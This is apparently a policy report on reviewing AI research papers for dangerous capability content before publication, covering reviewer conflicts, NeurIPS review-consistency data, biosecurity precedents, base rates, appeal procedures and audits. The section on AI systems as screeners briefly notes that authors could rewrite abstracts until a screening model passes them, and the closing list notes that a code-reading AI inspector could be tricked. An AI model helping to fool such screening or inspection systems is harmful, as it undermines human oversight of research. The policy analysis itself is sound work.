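An engineer at a leading laboratory may know that colleagues tried the same data method on a large model last year and that the saving disappeared. That knowledge would settle the case quickly, but the engineer's employer has an interest in the verdict. If the company already uses the method in secret, it benefits when the body keeps rivals from reading about it, so the engineer has a reason to exaggerate the danger. If the company has never thought of the method, the engineer learns it from the manuscript even if the body withholds it from everyone else. An honest engineer may also be unable to explain a verdict without revealing the company's own unpublished results.

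The body could therefore ask laboratories for facts and leave the judgment to others. It might ask four companies, in confidence, whether they have tested a method of this kind on a model with more than 100 billion weights and how much computing power it saved. If one company lied, the other three might contradict it. This safeguard fails if all four use the method and want to keep it from newcomers. The question also reveals roughly what the paper is about, so the body would have to mix it with questions about methods that nobody has submitted.

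Academics have no product to protect, but they don't know what AI companies have discovered and not published. A method that looks new to a professor may be two years old inside a company, so academic reviewers will tend to overestimate what a paper adds. They also aren't fully independent, because some rely on companies for grants or computing power, and in a small field such as interpretability a reviewer will often know the authors or compete with them. Former company staff know more about unpublished work, but their knowledge goes out of date quickly and they may still own shares in the company.

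Officials can hear the companies' confidential answers and keep them secret. Few have the technical knowledge to use those answers well, though the NSA's cryptographers were an exception. Officials also have a reason to be too strict, because the public may blame them for clearing a dangerous paper, but hardly anyone will complain about a useful paper that nobody has seen.

Officials can overrule specialists' judgments about which research is dangerous. In 2025 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research in the United States, had to identify projects that might count as dangerous "gain-of-function" research, broadly work that makes a pathogen more harmful. According to an NIH statement reposted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, staff at the agency's infectious disease institute drew up a list, then cut it to the projects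 they judged to meet the definition. The NIH called this inappropriate, and its principal deputy director ordered the staff to submit the full list for a temporary pause.

In July the NIH suspended funding for 40 experiments. Reason (2025) reported that even critics of gain-of-function research objected, because the list included work on bacteria and fungi that posed minimal public risk. The advocacy group Treatment Action Group counted at least 22 affected tuberculosis grants, many of them for basic studies that could lead to treatments and vaccines. The officials were pausing grants, not reviewing papers, but a publication body would make the same kind of error if it preferred a broad list to its own experts' judgement. The government has since moved towards outside review, and NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* gives federal agencies 90 days to establish a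 single independent review body.

A reasonable panel for AI papers would have two academics who train models, a safety researcher who can say what other safety researchers would lose if a paper were restricted, and an official who collects the laboratories' answers and passes on only what the other members need. Current laboratory staff would supply facts but not vote. This would address the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the panel would still have to make predictions that experts find hard.

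### Two conferences that reviewed the same papers twice

The NeurIPS conference has twice measured how often its reviewers agree. In 2014 its programme chairs picked about 10% of the submissions at random and sent each paper to two separate committees. The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale and didn't tell the reviewers about it. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, and Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, report the results:

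| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees reviewed | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (26%) | 203 (23%) |
| Disagreement expected if both had accepted papers at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Share of one committee's accepted papers that the other rejected | about 50% | about 51% |

The committees did only slightly better than chance. The 2021 figure makes them look slightly more consistent than they were, because it counts as agreement 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 27%.

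Many of the disputed papers were borderline. The 2021 chairs showed senior reviewers the other committee's reviews. In 48% of replies, the reviewers said that the paper could have gone either way. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right. For 24 papers, both committees were unanimous but reached opposite decisions, so a review body that saw only one of them would have thought the case was clear.

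Cortes and Lawrence traced much of the disagreement to individual opinion. They treated each score as the sum of the paper's shared quality, the reviewer's general strictness, and the reviewer's individual opinion of the paper. Once they had corrected for strictness, about half of the variation between scores came from individual opinion (a variance of 1.27, compared with 1.28 for shared quality). In their simulation, adding reviewers made decisions more consistent, but each extra reviewer helped less than the one before.

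Restricting a paper would be rare, unlike accepting one at a conference, and the NeurIPS committees agreed least about rare decisions. In 2021, one committee chose 29 of the duplicated papers for special presentations and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Disagreement was 35% lower than chance for ordinary acceptance but only 8% lower for special presentations. This may be partly because special presentations depend on taste as well as merit.

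Ethics flags are closer to a review body's task, since reviewers raise them because of a paper's possible consequences. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other 22, but they agreed on only three. Random flagging would have produced an overlap of less than one, so the reviewers were responding to something real in the papers, but chance still largely determined which papers they flagged. Beygelzimer and colleagues attribute the disagreement to reviewers being unsure what to flag. The flags covered concerns from privacy to plagiarism, and a body with one well-defined criterion might be more consistent.

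Agreement between committees does not show that their decisions are accurate. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly by accepting the papers with the most references. To test accuracy, they checked seven years later how many citations the 2014 papers had received. Among accepted papers, the quality score had almost no correlation with citations (0.05). Reviewers' answers to a separate question about whether a paper might have a major impact had a correlation of only 0.16 with citations, and the two committees' answers had a correlation of 0.27 with each other. One rejected paper received more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

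Reviewers were somewhat better at recognising weak papers. Among rejected papers, lower scores tended to go with fewer citations (a correlation of 0.22). A review body might therefore be able to clear the unimportant majority of papers but still be poor at identifying the few that will matter. Citations are an imperfect measure of whether a paper will matter, because researchers may cite it hundreds of times without any developer using it in a frontier model.

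A review body shouldn't rely on authors to predict their papers' effects either. In 2021 the typical NeurIPS author gave a paper a 70% chance of acceptance, when the acceptance rate was about 26%. Co-authors who had submitted more than one paper together disagreed over which was better about a third of the time.

### The bird flu papers

In late 2011, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, reviewed two papers submitted to *Science* and *Nature*. The papers came from teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, which had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. The board recommended publishing both papers without some details, which only people with a certified need to know would receive. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* notes that nobody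 had the authority to decide who those people were, because one team worked in the Netherlands and one of the journals was international.

In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting heard unpublished information about the experiments and favoured releasing the full papers after some work on how to explain them to the public. The board met again in late March and reversed its decision, recommending publication of revised versions of both papers, one of them by a vote of 12 to 6. The board said that new information had reduced its worry about immediate misuse and increased the expected benefit to public health. One member complained in a leaked letter that the board had looked for a way out of a difficult situation instead of rigorously weighing risks and benefits.

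The board may have been right both times, since the manuscripts and the evidence had changed, so its reversal doesn't measure error as cleanly as the NeurIPS experiments do. The vote is more troubling, because a third of the members still disagreed after months of study, though they all had the same evidence. Rappert adds that the board's official framework set out who should review what, but included no method for weighing future harm against future benefit. Reviewers for an AI body would be in much the same position if their only criterion were the word "significant".

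Reviewers also eventually allowed publication in the other famous cases that *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* lists: the reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus, experiments on H7N1 bird flu and the synthesis of horsepox.

### What journals found when they screened biology papers

Some journals began to screen biology papers for security risks in 2003. The American Society for Microbiology's journals sent three manuscripts from a sample of 16,000 for extra security review. Nature's publisher received 74,000 biology submissions between 2005 and 2008, identified 28 (about one in 2,600) as potentially dual-use and rejected none for that reason. The NSA objected to a larger share of cryptography papers, two of the 46 that Wallerstein counted.

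Dangerous papers may be rare in biology, but there are signs that editors also missed some. *One Study, Two Paths* describes a survey of 400 life science journals by Resnik and colleagues. Of the 155 that replied, 7.7% had a written policy on dual-use papers and 5.8% had reviewed such a paper in the previous five years. One editor had handled dual-use manuscripts without having heard the term.

Reviewers also tend to notice whatever has recently been in the news. In 2001 Australian scientists caused alarm with a paper on a modified mousepox virus that killed even immunised mice. The scientists later said that earlier work by others and their own follow-up work had also shown how to make viruses more lethal, yet these studies attracted little attention.

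Some researchers had already censored themselves. In a 2007 American survey, nearly one in six respondents said worries about bioterrorism had led them to change their research, their collaborators or what they told others. Only 16% of those invited completed the survey, and people who worry about the subject were probably more likely to reply. But if the most cautious scientists never submit their riskiest results, a journal will see few of those results.

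We therefore can't calculate an error rate from the journals' record. Nobody appears to have checked how many of the other 73,972 papers at Nature's publisher belonged with the 28. The journals do seem to have had few serious false positives, since they rejected no paper on security grounds.

### AI systems as screeners

An AI system could read every submission and send only the doubtful ones to people. Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, tried this on biology preprints:

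1. They collected the titles and abstracts of 52,713 preprints from 2024 and 2025.
2. A search for dangerous organisms, laboratory techniques and policy terms left 2,361 of them.
3. OpenAI's model GPT-4.1 scored the 1,000 most recent of these from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria, such as whether the work widened the range of animals a virus can infect.
4. The model repeated this twice more with the criteria in a different order. The researchers averaged the three scores and flagged any paper with an average of at least 3 on any criterion.

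The model flagged 232 of the 1,000. If the rest of the 2,361 were similar, it would have flagged about 1% of all the preprints, roughly 27 times the rate at Nature's publisher. Either the publisher's editors missed many papers or the model flags far too many. It's unclear which, because the team didn't have experts check the results on a large scale. One flagged paper examined how bat coronaviruses spread to people, a legitimate public health question, and mentioned how the viruses suppress the immune system and infect new hosts.

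Scores were also inconsistent across repeat runs. Sharma and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Only eight criteria reached 0.67, the usual minimum for tentative conclusions. Agreement was worst on synthesis routes (0.33) and details of weaponisation (0.40), which are among the things a security reviewer would most want to identify. The choice of model mattered even more. GPT-4.1 gave the preprints an average score of 1.16, while the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b gave them 0.19, so a threshold that suits one model could be useless with the other.

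But GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b gave almost no points to randomly chosen papers from outside the keyword list. They seem much better at ruling out irrelevant papers than at ranking the relevant ones.

AI systems screen papers well when the criteria are clear. Medical researchers who combine earlier studies first sort hundreds of abstracts by fixed rules, such as which patients a study covers. In *Closing the screening gap but not the writing gap*, a model sorted 370 records, keeping 86% of the relevant ones (95% confidence interval 65% to 97%) and excluding 99% of the others. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* found that models caught about as many relevant papers as people did, but people were better at excluding irrelevant ones. According to *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026), results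 depend heavily on how clearly people write the criteria, and researchers don't yet recommend that models replace human screeners entirely.

"The paper describes a method for training language models" is a clear criterion of this kind. Judging whether the method would significantly help a leading developer requires a forecast, so success with medical abstracts is weak evidence that a model can do this. Newer models may forecast better than GPT-4.1, but they would need testing.

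A screening model would also bring new problems. Authors with access to the same model could rewrite an abstract until it passed. If the model belonged to a company, the body would be sending confidential manuscripts to a possible competitor of the authors. The body could run an open-weight model on its own computers and keep the model's instructions secret. The model should also be given full papers, since Sharma and colleagues' model was not given the methods sections, which contain the most usable details.

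### Why most stopped papers could be harmless

Even fairly accurate reviewers will mostly stop the wrong papers if very few papers warrant restriction. Suppose a body receives 10,000 papers. Of these, 100 warrant restriction, 200 are harmless safety papers and 9,700 are other harmless papers. Reviewers catch 80% of the papers that warrant restriction. They wrongly stop 20% of the safety papers, which often resemble capability papers, and 5% of the rest. More accurate reviewers might catch the same 80% but wrongly stop only 5% and 1%. These numbers are illustrative:

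| | Papers received | Stopped with 20% and 5% errors | Stopped with 5% and 1% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warrant restriction | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Harmless safety papers | 200 | 40 | 10 |
| Other harmless papers | 9,700 | 485 | 97 |
| Total | 10,000 | 605 | 187 |
| Share of stops that are right | | 13% | 43% |

The less accurate reviewers stop 605 papers, but only 80 of them rightly. This is still much better than chance, since 605 papers picked at random would include about six that warrant restriction. The reviewers also miss 20 dangerous papers and wrongly stop 40 safety papers. Most of the papers they stop are harmless because there are so many harmless papers to begin with. Wrongly stopping 5% of 9,700 harmless papers means stopping 485, about six times as many as the reviewers rightly stop.

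The base rate here is 1%. If it were 10%, with 1,000 papers that warranted restriction, the same reviewers would rightly stop 800 and wrongly stop 480, so 63% of their decisions to stop a paper would be right. If it were 0.1%, they would rightly stop 8 and wrongly stop about 530, and only 1.5% would be right. To work out how often its decisions to stop a paper are right, a body therefore needs the base rate as well as its reviewers' error rates, and nobody knows the true base rate for AI papers.

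The example probably understates the loss to safety research. Safety papers are 2% of the total in the example, but about 8% in recent counts at the large conferences. If 800 of the 10,000 papers were harmless safety papers, the less accurate reviewers would stop 160 of them.

Someone who greatly fears capability advances could still accept the first result. The reviewers stop between six and seven harmless papers for each dangerous one, so the scheme is worthwhile if the benefit of stopping one dangerous paper outweighs the harm of delaying seven harmless ones. This position is coherent, but it requires estimating both effects, and the benefit shrinks if other researchers would soon publish the same dangerous results.

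Checking papers in two stages would reduce the false positives. Suppose an automatic screen flags 95 of the 100 dangerous papers and 10% of the harmless ones, or 1,085 in total. If the less accurate reviewers then read only these, they would stop about 129 papers, of which 76 (59%) warrant restriction. This calculation assumes that the screen and the reviewers make unrelated mistakes. A safety paper that the screen misclassifies as capability work will often look like capability work to a reviewer too, so the real percentage would be lower.

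### How many papers there are

Submissions to NeurIPS grew from 1,678 in 2014 to 9,122 in 2021. The 2021 conference needed more than 8,000 reviewers and gave nearly every paper at least three reviews. The twelve AI conferences that Roytburg and Miller counted accepted about 17,000 papers a year between 2020 and 2025. If they all accepted about a quarter of submissions, as NeurIPS did in 2021, they received roughly 66,000 submissions a year. At the error rates in the first example, a body that reviewed them all would stop about 4,000 papers a year.

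Many of those submissions are resubmitted papers. Cortes and Lawrence traced 680 of the papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 and found that 427 had been published elsewhere. Suppose a body judged each submission afresh. In two attempts, a harmless paper with a 5% chance of being stopped each time would have nearly a 10% chance of being stopped at least once, and a dangerous paper that reviewers miss 20% of the time would have a 36% chance of getting through at least once. The body should therefore recognise resubmissions and keep its earlier verdict unless the paper has changed.

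AI-written papers could lower the base rate. Suppose AI tools let researchers write three times as many papers, with the same proportion of safety work, but the number of important discoveries stays the same. The body now receives 30,000 papers, of which 100 still warrant restriction. The less accurate reviewers stop 1,665 papers and are right about only 5% of them. If AI also increases the number of important discoveries, the base rate may not fall, but the reviewers will still have three times as much to read.

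Some reviewers would probably use AI to cope, whether or not the body allowed it. *Detecting LLM-generated peer reviews* cites an estimate that reviewers used AI help for at least 15.8% of reviews at the 2024 ICLR conference. Those reviews often gave higher scores than reviews written without AI. If all three members of a panel paste the manuscript into the same chatbot, the panel could in effect have only one independent reviewer.

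### A trial on old papers

A government could test such a body before giving it any power. Independent panels would judge papers from several years ago as if they were new, without being told what happened next. Researchers would then compare the panels' verdicts with the papers' later effects.

If the base rate were 1%, a random sample of 1,300 papers would contain only about 13 that warranted restriction, far too few to measure how many the panels catch. The organisers could instead choose 100 papers that turned out to warrant restriction, 200 harmless safety papers and 1,000 other harmless papers for the trial. With 100 dangerous papers, they could measure a catch rate of 80% to within about 8 percentage points. They need more of the other harmless papers because even a small error rate on that group matters a lot, and with 1,000 they could distinguish an error rate of 1% from one of 3%.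 They would then use these rates to calculate what would happen at the expected base rate. They would not tell the panels how unusual the mixture was.

It would run as follows:

1. The organisers write down the criterion and the results that would count as failure.
2. Developers say in confidence which published methods they used in their largest models and roughly how much each one helped.
3. Two outcome panels use this evidence to decide, with full hindsight, which papers warranted restriction. They work separately.
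4. Two review panels read each manuscript as its authors first submitted it, without names, and a list of what was already public on that date. They too work separately.
5. Each reviewer records a verdict, the expected gain, the probability that a leading developer will use the method within two years, and whether the paper looks familiar.
6. The organisers compare the panels with each other, with the outcomes and with a simple rule, such as stopping every paper whose abstract mentions training efficiency.

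The organisers should send the same papers to panels of laboratory staff and panels of academics. If laboratory staff stopped competitors' papers much more often than academics did, and the outcomes didn't justify the difference, that would be evidence of a conflict of interest. The body could also use the recorded probabilities to choose its permanent reviewers by how well they predict instead of by reputation.

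Keeping reviewers ignorant of the outcome is the weakest part of the plan. Every expert would recognise the InstructGPT paper, so it would be useful only for practice. Even with obscure papers, reviewers today know which kinds of method succeeded. Someone reading a 2019 paper on language models, for example, knows how capable those models became. An AI screener has the same problem unless its training data ends before the paper appeared. The organisers can report results separately for papers that reviewers recognised, but they can't remove general hindsight.

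The trial would therefore make reviewers look better than they are. Their failure would be strong evidence against the scheme. If they passed, the organisers should run a second trial on new submissions, recording the reviewers' verdicts in secret while every paper is published as usual, and check those verdicts two years later. This would delay any rule by at least two years, which supporters of urgent restrictions would find hard to accept. They could ask for a temporary rule limited to the largest capability gains while the second trial runs.

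### Results that should stop the scheme

The exact limits are a matter of judgement, but a government could reasonably abandon the scheme after any of these results:

- **The outcome panels disagree with each other.** If they share fewer than two-thirds of the papers that either panel says warranted restriction, the criterion is too vague to apply even with hindsight.
- **The review panels choose different papers.** If fewer than half of the papers that one panel stops are also on the other's list, an author's fate depends mainly on which panel reads the paper. The NeurIPS ethics flags would have failed this test badly.
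- **The panels stop more than 5% of the harmless safety papers.** At the higher rate of 20%, the body would hold back a fifth of the research it was supposed to protect.
- **They catch fewer than half of the papers that warranted restriction.** The scheme would then burden everyone and leave most of the problem in place.
- **They do no better than the simple rule.** The body could save the cost of the experts, though it would probably conclude that neither method was good enough.
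- **Fewer than half of the stops would be right at the expected base rate.** With a base rate of 1% and a catch rate of 80%, reviewers could wrongly stop no more than 0.8% of harmless papers.

The last limit is so strict that even the more accurate reviewers in the example would fail it, because only 43% of their stops are right. A government that considered dangerous papers much worse than lost research could set the limit at 30% or 20%, as long as it did so before seeing the results.

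A body that failed could narrow its criterion and try again, but it would need a new set of papers. Otherwise, it could adjust the wording until the criterion gave the right answers for the old ones.

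## Setting deadlines, partial release, appeals and audits

A slow review can do harm even if it reaches the right verdict. Adleman's 1980 grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF) limited this risk with a 60-day review clause. Under the wording Wallerstein reproduces, Adleman had to delay publication during the review, but he could publish if officials did not finish within 60 days of receiving the material. If they classified the results, he had to help secure all his notes and papers.

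Sixty days is a long time in AI, though it was short for cipher machines that stayed in use for decades. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead on Epoch AI's index of general capability changed 17 times between February 2024 and early summer 2026. The median time in the lead was about seven weeks.

### An evaluation under a 60-day hold

Epoch AI lists OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro with a release date of 5 March 2026. A higher-scoring successor, GPT-5.5 Pro, came out exactly seven weeks later. Suppose an outside group had started to test GPT-5.4 Pro on the day of its release and finished its paper in four weeks:

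| Date in 2026 | Event | Day of review |
|---|---|---|
| 5 March | OpenAI releases GPT-5.4 Pro and the group starts testing. | |
| 2 April | The group submits its paper for review. | 0 |
| 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 Pro. | 21 |
| 28 May | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.8, which also scores higher than GPT-5.4 Pro. | 56 |
| 1 June | The reviewers clear the paper. | 60 |

Without review, the results would have been public three weeks before the successor arrived. The hold delayed them until 39 days after its arrival. With a 14-day review, they would have come out one week before it.

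The paper would still be worth reading in June, because some businesses keep using older models, a successor may have the same faults, and researchers need old results to see trends. But it would come too late for a company that had to decide in April whether to let GPT-5.4 Pro handle its accounts.

Other safety papers age more slowly. A proof about when a system will accept correction doesn't depend on any particular model. The induction heads paper described a mechanism found in many transformers, so it stayed useful as models changed. Even an evaluation can stay relevant if it covers a model with public weights, because people keep their copies.

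The difference is easier to see with numbers. Suppose an evaluation of one model loses half its usefulness every seven weeks, an interpretability study every two years and a theoretical alignment paper every five years. These rates are guesses:

| Paper | Usefulness lost after 14 days | After 60 days | After 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of one model | 18% | 57% | 92% |
| Interpretability study | 1% | 6% | 16% |
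| Alignment theory | under 1% | 2% | 7% |

A six-month embargo like Google DeepMind's would therefore make the evaluation nearly worthless but do little harm to the theory. A review body should set much shorter deadlines for evaluations than for papers on training methods, which may also need more checking.

### Review before or during submission to a journal

The Study Group's scheme saved time by letting the NSA and a journal read a manuscript at the same time. If the agency took 60 days and the journal took 150, the author waited 150 days instead of the 210 it would have taken if the agency had insisted on going first.

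The NSA disliked journal referees having copies of papers, but for AI papers, a few referees are a smaller concern than the many authors who already post their manuscripts online. Scher adds that computer scientists sometimes work semi-publicly, such as in public code repositories, and would have to stop in high-risk areas. A review body could let conference referees read a paper in confidence while it made its own decision, as long as the authors posted neither the paper nor the code. The referees might leak the paper, but authors would be less likely to miss a conference deadline and wait months for the next one.

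### When the reviewers miss the deadline

The NSF's clause let the researcher publish if officials took too long. The alternative is to hold a paper until the review body approves it.

Suppose a body receives 120 papers a week and can read 100. If it holds papers until approval, 1,040 will be waiting after a year, more than ten weeks' work. If it clears papers by default, it will release about 20 unread each week. If 1% of papers warrant restriction, about ten of those will be released unread in a year. Holding papers until approval would stop those ten, but it would also keep about 1,030 harmless papers waiting.

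Both rules create bad incentives. Under clearance by default, an author with something to hide can submit when reviewers are busiest, and hurried reviewers may object to anything doubtful just to pause the deadline. Under a hold until approval, officials have no reason to hurry. They can suppress a paper by never ruling on it, which leaves the author with no decision to appeal.

Clearance by default is the better rule for most papers, because everyone can see when the body misses a deadline. The body could get one extension for a paper that seems to contain a dramatic capability gain. Even so, officials may struggle to keep up. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of American law, warns of a mismatch between bureaucratic timelines and the pace of AI progress.

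### Publishing part of a paper

Suppose an alignment team finds a training method that makes a model's reasoning easier for people to check. The method also needs only a fifth of the usual computing power, which is a dramatic saving. The reviewers don't have to choose between publishing the whole paper and suppressing it:

| Option | What the public gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | The paper without the settings that produce the saving | Skilled readers may work out the settings from the remaining results. |
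| Delayed code | The paper now and the code in six months | A leading developer can write its own code, but a student may not be able to. |
| Finding without the recipe | The fact that such a method exists and how well it works | Rivals learn that it is worth looking for. |
| Trusted group | A short notice, while vetted researchers get everything | Nobody else can check the result, and members may leak it. |

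Publishing a finding without its method doesn't help if the finding itself is the sensitive part. In 1940, physicists reportedly led by Leo Szilard held back results that might have helped Germany build an atomic bomb. Probably the most important was a measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons, which showed that graphite would work very well in a reactor. German scientists got a similar measurement wrong, rejected graphite and turned to heavy water, but never obtained enough of it. Mark and Scher quote a history of the episode.

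A one-sentence notice that graphite worked would have given the secret away. Szilard's case is good evidence that withholding a paper can matter, but secrecy helped only because the German measurement of graphite was wrong.

The best choice for the alignment paper is probably to publish the team's evidence that people can check the model's reasoning, leave out the saving and the settings, and give the full method to vetted safety researchers. The reviewers should also say when they will release the rest.

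### Who gets into the trusted group

In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Soares favours a network of people from different organisations who share their findings freely with each other and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. One commenter proposed confidentiality agreements, central lists of trusted people and organisations, and perhaps a forum off the public internet. The commenter accepted that this would slow research but could think of nothing better.

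Students, independent researchers and others whom no member knows are the most likely to be left out. A group that depended on government vetting would also exclude many foreigners. Some researchers would refuse to join because they want to criticise AI companies openly and fear that a confidentiality agreement would stop them.

Company staff are a harder case because many experienced safety researchers work for the developers of the most advanced models. Admitting them to the group gives the recipe to people whose employers could use it immediately, but excluding them loses the group much of its expertise, and the alignment method may then never reach the models that most need it. A company could promise to keep the recipe within its safety team, but outsiders would find it hard to check whether it had.

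A member may leak a paper without stealing it, by changing jobs and remembering the method, advising a friend to "try something in that direction", or pasting the manuscript into a commercial chatbot. Someone may also pass on a copy, as happened with Merkle's paper. By the calculation used earlier for Conjecture's staff, 200 members who are each 99% reliable would keep a secret 13% of the time, while 20 such members would keep it 82% of the time. The body should therefore choose a small group for each paper instead of sending every paper to one long list.

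### Appeals and the courts

The NSA's director named two of the five members of the Study Group's appeal committee and the President's science adviser named the other three, so the agency's choices couldn't outvote the rest. But researchers chose none of the members. Because the scheme was voluntary, an author who lost an appeal could still publish. Wallerstein mentions no case that reached the committee.

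In a compulsory scheme, an author who loses such an appeal needs a court. American law treats prior restraint, a government ban on speech before anyone has heard or read it, with great suspicion. The best-known procedural safeguards come from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Freedman had shown a film at his Baltimore cinema without first sending it to the state's censors. Maryland admitted that they would have licensed the film, but convicted him anyway. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction and required any such system to have these safeguards:

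- The censor must prove that the Constitution doesn't protect the film.
- Within a short, fixed period, the censor must either license the film or go to court. Any ban before the court rules must last no longer than necessary.
- The court must reach a final decision promptly.

The justices reasoned that a censor, whose "business is to censor", may care less about free expression than an independent court does. Maryland's record supports this: the state's highest court had overruled the board in every reported case. The board had no deadline. In the only reported case that gave the length of an appeal, the first ruling took four months and the final one six. The justices worried that a film's owner could win and still miss the best time to show it, a problem much like the one faced by the evaluators of GPT-5.4 Pro. They pointed to a faster New York procedure for obscene books, which required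 the judge to rule within two days of the hearing.

Two of the justices would have banned film censorship altogether, however quickly the censors decided. The safeguards nearly ended it anyway. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Freedman v. Maryland*, all the other states that still censored films stopped within two years, while Maryland rewrote its law and continued until 1981. The Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to Chicago's film rules in *Teitel Film Corp. v. Cusack*.

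A body that reviewed AI papers would probably need more than good procedure to be lawful. Mark and Scher think safeguards like these could make a licensing system for AI models lawful. But they expect courts to treat the classification of AI research as a "classic prior restraint", which is lawful only if publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. In 1979, a federal judge found that the government had met that standard and stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the design of the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter on the same subject, so no higher court decided whether the judge was right. A ban on publishing a method that saves 15% of computing power would almost certainly fail this test, and a ban on one that saves far more might fail too.

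The government has a stronger case against people who have agreed to have their work reviewed. Pierce cites a Supreme Court decision that enforced such an agreement against a former CIA employee who had written a book. A funding agency could make review a condition of its grants, as the NSF did, but this would not cover researchers who took no public money.

Secret evidence would complicate any appeal. Mark and Scher note that officials often avoid prosecuting leaks because a trial might reveal more secrets. Similarly, a review body that relied on confidential answers from AI companies couldn't defend its decision in an open hearing. The hearing would have to be private, with a vetted expert who could see the answers and argue for the author.

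### A procedure for AI papers

The following procedure combines short deadlines with an appeal and a court's decision:

1. On day 0, the authors send their manuscript to the body and, if they wish, to a conference. They mark each passage that describes a method for building or running AI models, and they don't post the paper online.
2. By day 3, the body clears every paper that contains no such passage, including most evaluations. An automatic screen looks for passages that the authors failed to mark.
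3. By day 14, a panel clears the remaining papers or restricts particular passages. It writes down the expected capability gain and who could use it. The authors can publish everything else immediately. If the gain looks dramatic, the body can extend the deadline once, to day 45, to test the method on models of several sizes.
4. If the body misses a deadline, the authors can publish the whole paper.
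5. The authors have a week to appeal to five people who took no part in the decision. The body names two, scientific societies name two, and a retired judge leads the committee. The body must justify its restriction, and the committee must rule within a week.
6. If the committee supports the restriction and the authors still object, the body has a week to ask a court to confirm it. Otherwise the restriction ends.
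7. Every restriction ends after six months unless the body proves its case again. It ends immediately if someone else publishes the same material.

Under this procedure, the evaluation of GPT-5.4 Pro could have appeared by 5 April, 18 days before the successor. A dispute over a training method would reach a court by day 35, or by day 66 if the body used its extension. The alignment paper's evidence about readable reasoning could appear while the dispute continued.

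In the first step, authors identify methods but don't have to judge how dangerous those methods are. By contrast, a 1982 presidential order required researchers with federal grants to make the first judgment about whether their results needed classification. AI researchers would find that judgment much harder than recognising a training method.

People who fear that capability advances could lead to human extinction may object to the six-month limit. Scher and colleagues want their agreement to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. The procedure allows unlimited renewals, so it doesn't force the body to release a dangerous method. But the body would need staff to defend old restrictions as well as read new papers, and it might fail to get a restriction renewed because its experts had left.

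Scher and colleagues would introduce their agreement in stages, starting with transparency and measures to build confidence. A review body could likewise run this procedure on a voluntary basis and publish its record before any government made participation compulsory.

### Signs of failure

The NSA's count of submitted papers could not include research that nobody did. Pierce reports that one scientist turned down an NSF grant for cryptography because he feared that the NSA would control his funding and research. An AI review body would have to look for such effects deliberately:

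| Sign | How to look for it | A harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers avoid some topics. | Compare the number of papers on reviewed topics in countries with and without review, and survey researchers anonymously. | The topic has gone out of fashion. |
| Authors don't submit their papers. | Take a random sample of published papers and check how many should have gone to the body. | The rules are unclear. |
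| Authors relabel capability work as safety work. | Give reviewers the methods sections without titles or abstracts, and compare their labels with the authors'. | Researchers are doing more safety work. |
| Restrictions never end. | Publish the age of the oldest restriction and the share that the body renews. | Nobody else has found the method. |

None of these signs is conclusive by itself. However, if the number of papers on one topic fell by half in countries with review but kept growing elsewhere, the review body should first suspect that its own rules caused the drop.

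### What an audit should count

Unlike the NSA in its later years, an AI body should publish exact figures every year, since totals needn't reveal what any withheld paper contained. They should cover:

- papers received, cleared and restricted, with separate figures for alignment, interpretability and evaluation
- the median time to a decision, the time for the slowest tenth of papers, and the number of missed deadlines
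- appeals, court cases and how many the authors won
- restrictions that ended because someone else published the same material, and how soon that happened
- known leaks, and the number of people who had access to each leaked paper
- requests from safety researchers for withheld material, and how many the body refused

Readers can't tell from counts alone whether the decisions were right. Independent auditors should therefore reread a random sample of cleared papers and, if there are few enough, every restricted one. Suppose the body cleared 5,000 papers and the auditors reread 200, finding none that should have been restricted. The error rate among cleared papers could still be as high as about 1.5%, or 75 papers. To lower that limit to 15 papers, the auditors would have to reread about 1,000 and still find no errors.

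The body shouldn't choose its own auditors, and they shouldn't work for an AI company. Auditors would need to see withheld papers, so each audit would slightly increase the chance of a leak.

### Finding research that nobody submits

A body that only reads manuscripts will miss a secret project that never produces one. Scher's 2026 paper for MIRI lists 28 ways to check whether people are complying with a ban on some AI research. Review before publication is one of them, and most of the others involve watching people, code or computers. Some could help auditors:

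- Whistleblowers could report hidden research. Scher's model is an American programme for reporting financial misconduct, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010.
- Several employees from different divisions of a company could sign a statement that it is doing no banned research. This would be cheap but wouldn't stop a skilled cheat.
- Inspectors could work inside AI companies full-time, as they have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.
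- An AI system could read a company's code and report only possible violations, so that human inspectors didn't see its other secrets. The inspectors would have to make sure that the system read all the code and that nobody could trick it.
- Outside testers could look for models that had improved without an obvious reason. A surprising score would justify an investigation but wouldn't prove a violation.

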